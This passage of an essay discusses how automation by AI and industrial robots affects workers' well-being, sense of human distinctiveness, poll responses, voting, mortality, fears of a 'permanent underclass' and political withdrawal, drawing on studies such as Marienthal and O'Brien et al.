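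Other research suggests that people mind losing their part in the work. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* found that people who had only a passive role in the early, creative stage could end up less satisfied and produce worse work. Better writers may lose more when AI takes over the creative part, because they have more to contribute. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Usage on Affective Work Well-Being* cites studies in which employees found their work more meaningful when they took part in decisions and remained accountable for the outcome. A programmer who decides what his AI should build may therefore be content even though it writes better code than he does. The researchers in Braun's report suggest that employers alternate between tasks with AI and tasks without it.

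Physical robots can also have unpleasant effects on people who keep their jobs. Machine Design's *The 'Robot Stole my Job' Debate Rages on* describes a study of 118 engineers at an Indian car manufacturer, where those who worked with industrial robots reported more burnout and rudeness at work. In a related online experiment with 400 people, short exercises that encouraged participants to think well of themselves reduced the negative effects, so the harm may come partly from how people interpret the robots' arrival.

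People may also protect their self-respect by changing their view of what makes humans special. The psychologists Santoro and Monin (2023) ran five studies on this with 5,111 participants. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, about 400 people in the main test read an article on advances in AI and about 400 read one about the remarkable abilities of trees. Both groups then rated how essential 20 attributes were to being human. The AI group gave higher ratings to attributes that people don't expect machines to have, such as morality, personality and relationships.

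Redefining what is essentially human is a useful defence, since a person who decides that kindness is the essence of humanity has little to fear from a program that plays chess. SPSP, a society of social psychologists, asks in its summary how long people can keep doing this as machines acquire more of the traits on the list. People may always find another trait, and it isn't dishonest to value kindness more once machines can do arithmetic easily. But the ratings don't show whether anyone felt better afterwards, and people can redefine what matters as often as they like without gaining any influence.

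### What polls ask

Opinion polls on AI mostly ask about concern, and the answers depend heavily on what the question mentions. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked roughly 5,000 American adults whether they would like more control over how AI is used in their lives or were comfortable with the amount they had, and about six in ten wanted more. In an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 71 per cent said they were concerned about AI "putting too many people out of work permanently". In a YouGov poll of Americans that summer, 43 per cent were very or somewhat concerned about the possibility that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth".

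None of these questions measures the fear of irrelevance. Someone who wants more control over AI in their own life may only want to stop their phone from summarising their messages, which has little to do with who directs world affairs. People can also worry about something without thinking it likely, as a parent may worry about a plane crash every time her son flies. And a question that names a frightening outcome may prompt people to worry about it, although 57 per cent did not choose either of the two most worried answers when YouGov asked about human extinction.

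In Pew's surveys, Americans worry more about AI's effect on other people's jobs than on their own. In 2024, 64 per cent of American adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the country over the next twenty years, but in a separate survey that autumn only 32 per cent of workers thought it would mean fewer opportunities for them personally. The groups differ, since many adults don't work, but the gap is large. Perhaps most people think their own work is harder to automate than other people's.

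All these polls were taken before the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, and well before machines began to outperform mathematicians, so levels of concern may have changed a great deal since. Pollsters could learn more about feelings of irrelevance by asking people whether they expect to have more or less influence over their country's future in ten years, and then asking why, without mentioning AI until the second question.

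### Robots, votes and deaths

Researchers know more about the effects of industrial robots, which have been replacing factory workers for decades. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) studied voting in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. To measure each person's exposure to robots, they estimated which jobs someone of the same age, education and so on would probably have had before the robots came. Asking whether people worked beside robots would have missed those who had already lost factory jobs to them and now, for example, drove taxis.

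Suppose such a man would have had a 60 per cent chance of being a machine operator and a 40 per cent chance of being a teacher. If the operator's job scores 0.8 for how easily robots could do it and the teacher's scores 0.1, his score is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.52. A woman with a 10 per cent chance of being an operator and a 90 per cent chance of being a teacher scores 0.17. Anelli and colleagues then multiplied scores like these by how quickly each country was installing robots. In the same country and year, the man is therefore about three times as exposed as the woman, whatever jobs they now have.

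People at higher estimated risk of losing work to robots were more likely to support radical-right parties. The pattern remained when the researchers adjusted for other explanations, including hostility to immigration, traditional values and a feeling of losing status. People at higher risk also reported worse economic conditions and less confidence in their ability to influence politics. Both economic conditions and a sense of powerlessness may therefore contribute to this support, but the study can't determine how much each matters. Because it estimates risk, it also can't identify the people who actually lost work to robots.

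People who fear being replaced by robots sometimes direct their anger at immigrants rather than at the companies that buy the robots. Esade's *The invisible shift* describes experiments in which people who imagined a robot taking their job were more likely to say that immigrant workers should be the first to lose theirs. The researchers see this as zero-sum thinking, in which any gain by machines or outsiders must be a loss for locals. Esade also mentions that anti-immigrant parties have gained support in European regions that use more AI, but those regions differ in so many other ways that this is weak evidence that AI is the cause.

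The most serious harm appears in death records. *Death by Robots?* (O'Brien et al., 2022) compared parts of the United States that adopted industrial robots at different speeds between 1993 and 2007. It estimated that one additional robot per 1,000 workers led to about eight more deaths a year per 100,000 men aged 45 to 54, and about four more per 100,000 women of that age. For men, this is an increase of roughly 1.5 per cent over the 2000 national rate of about 540 deaths per 100,000 in that age group. Overdoses, suicide, homicide and heart disease all contributed, in proportions that varied by group.

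To separate the effect of robots from that of a local recession, O'Brien and colleagues used the spread of robots in the same industries in other countries to predict where American firms would adopt them. This gives much stronger evidence of a causal effect than a simple comparison of robot-heavy towns with others. But they studied places, so they can't tell whether the men who died had lost jobs themselves, or what they lost with the job if they had. Laid-off Americans often lose health insurance as well as wages. The harm to middle-aged men appeared smaller in states with more generous health coverage and unemployment benefits. This suggests that the harm came from losing money and medical care, though generous benefits may also make people feel less abandoned.

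These results come from cases where robots put some people out of work while most people kept their jobs. We can't tell from research on car factories whether losing a job is worse in a society that still admires workers than in one where hardly anyone works. The person who loses it may suffer more because others still admire workers, or he may suffer less because he can still hope to find another job.

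### The permanent underclass

Since about 2025, people in the technology industry have half-joked online that they have only a few years left to escape the "permanent underclass". The idea is that AI will soon do all valuable work, so nobody will be able to get rich by working, and only people who already own shares, and their children, will stay out of the underclass. Amodei's more serious warning was mainly about people whose abilities AI overtakes first.

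The phrase combines being poor with being low in rank, but a person can be one without the other. In Restrepo's model, workers' share of income falls towards zero, though their wages may hold up. Someone who owns no stock could then live better than a doctor does now and still have no chance of catching up with the machines' owners. Keynes would have recognised her complaint as the old wish to be ahead of the neighbours. If she were poor, a government payment could fix that, but it would do little for her rank unless it also gave her a stake in what the machines produce.

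The claim that an underclass created by AI would be permanent needs the most support. The Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal introduced the word "underclass" to the American debate in 1963, partly because he feared that new technology would leave a growing group of people unemployable and cut off from the rest of the nation. By 1969 American unemployment had fallen to 3.5 per cent. Many poor neighbourhoods stayed poor, so he wasn't entirely wrong, but most workers could still find jobs. The machines he had in mind could do far fewer jobs than AI can, so his example is a reason for caution about such predictions, not proof that workers will find jobs again. Even if AI did every job, governments could still tax wealth and inheritance or give everyone shares. An underclass would be permanent only if its members could no longer make governments do this, which is what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

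Whether or not it is accurate, the phrase encourages people to try to join the owners rather than withdraw or turn to politics. A young engineer who believes it may work eighty hours a week at a start-up, hoping to become one. That could be a reasonable choice for her, but it doesn't reduce the number of people left behind, and it may hasten the future she fears.

### Withdrawal or politics

People in Marienthal became less politically active under mass unemployment, contrary to Duvenaud's prediction that it would produce full-time activists. They had more time for politics than ever, but all the parties lost members even after cutting their fees, and the Social Democrats lost a third of theirs. The 1932 election campaign was quiet, and the parties' shares of the vote hardly changed. Almost the only young people who stayed politically active were those who still had jobs.

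The voters whom Anelli and colleagues studied did respond politically, but many of them were still working, and voting takes less effort than running a party branch. People may fight while they fear losing their place and give up once they have lost it. This is only a guess from two very different studies, and a village of hungry weavers in 1932 is a poor model for people who have a secure income and can use AI to draft a petition. But if the guess is right, people who want a say over AI would do better to organise before it takes their jobs than to count on having more time afterwards.

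Workers replaced by AI might find it harder to resist than earlier workers did. Christoph Fuchs, one of the researchers behind the robot experiments, suggests that employees' representatives may resist automation less strongly than outsourcing. Losing a job to a machine feels less insulting than losing it to another person, and it is hard to resent a machine. A union that wanted its members to act would probably have to remind them that a manager chose to buy the machine.

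The villagers of Marienthal had stopped going to debates about the future of Austria, but they stayed involved in groups that offered them something they could use. The workers' cycling club lost no members, because it paid for the insurance on their bicycles. A Catholic children's organisation and a society that arranged cremations both grew, because they were useful to their members too.
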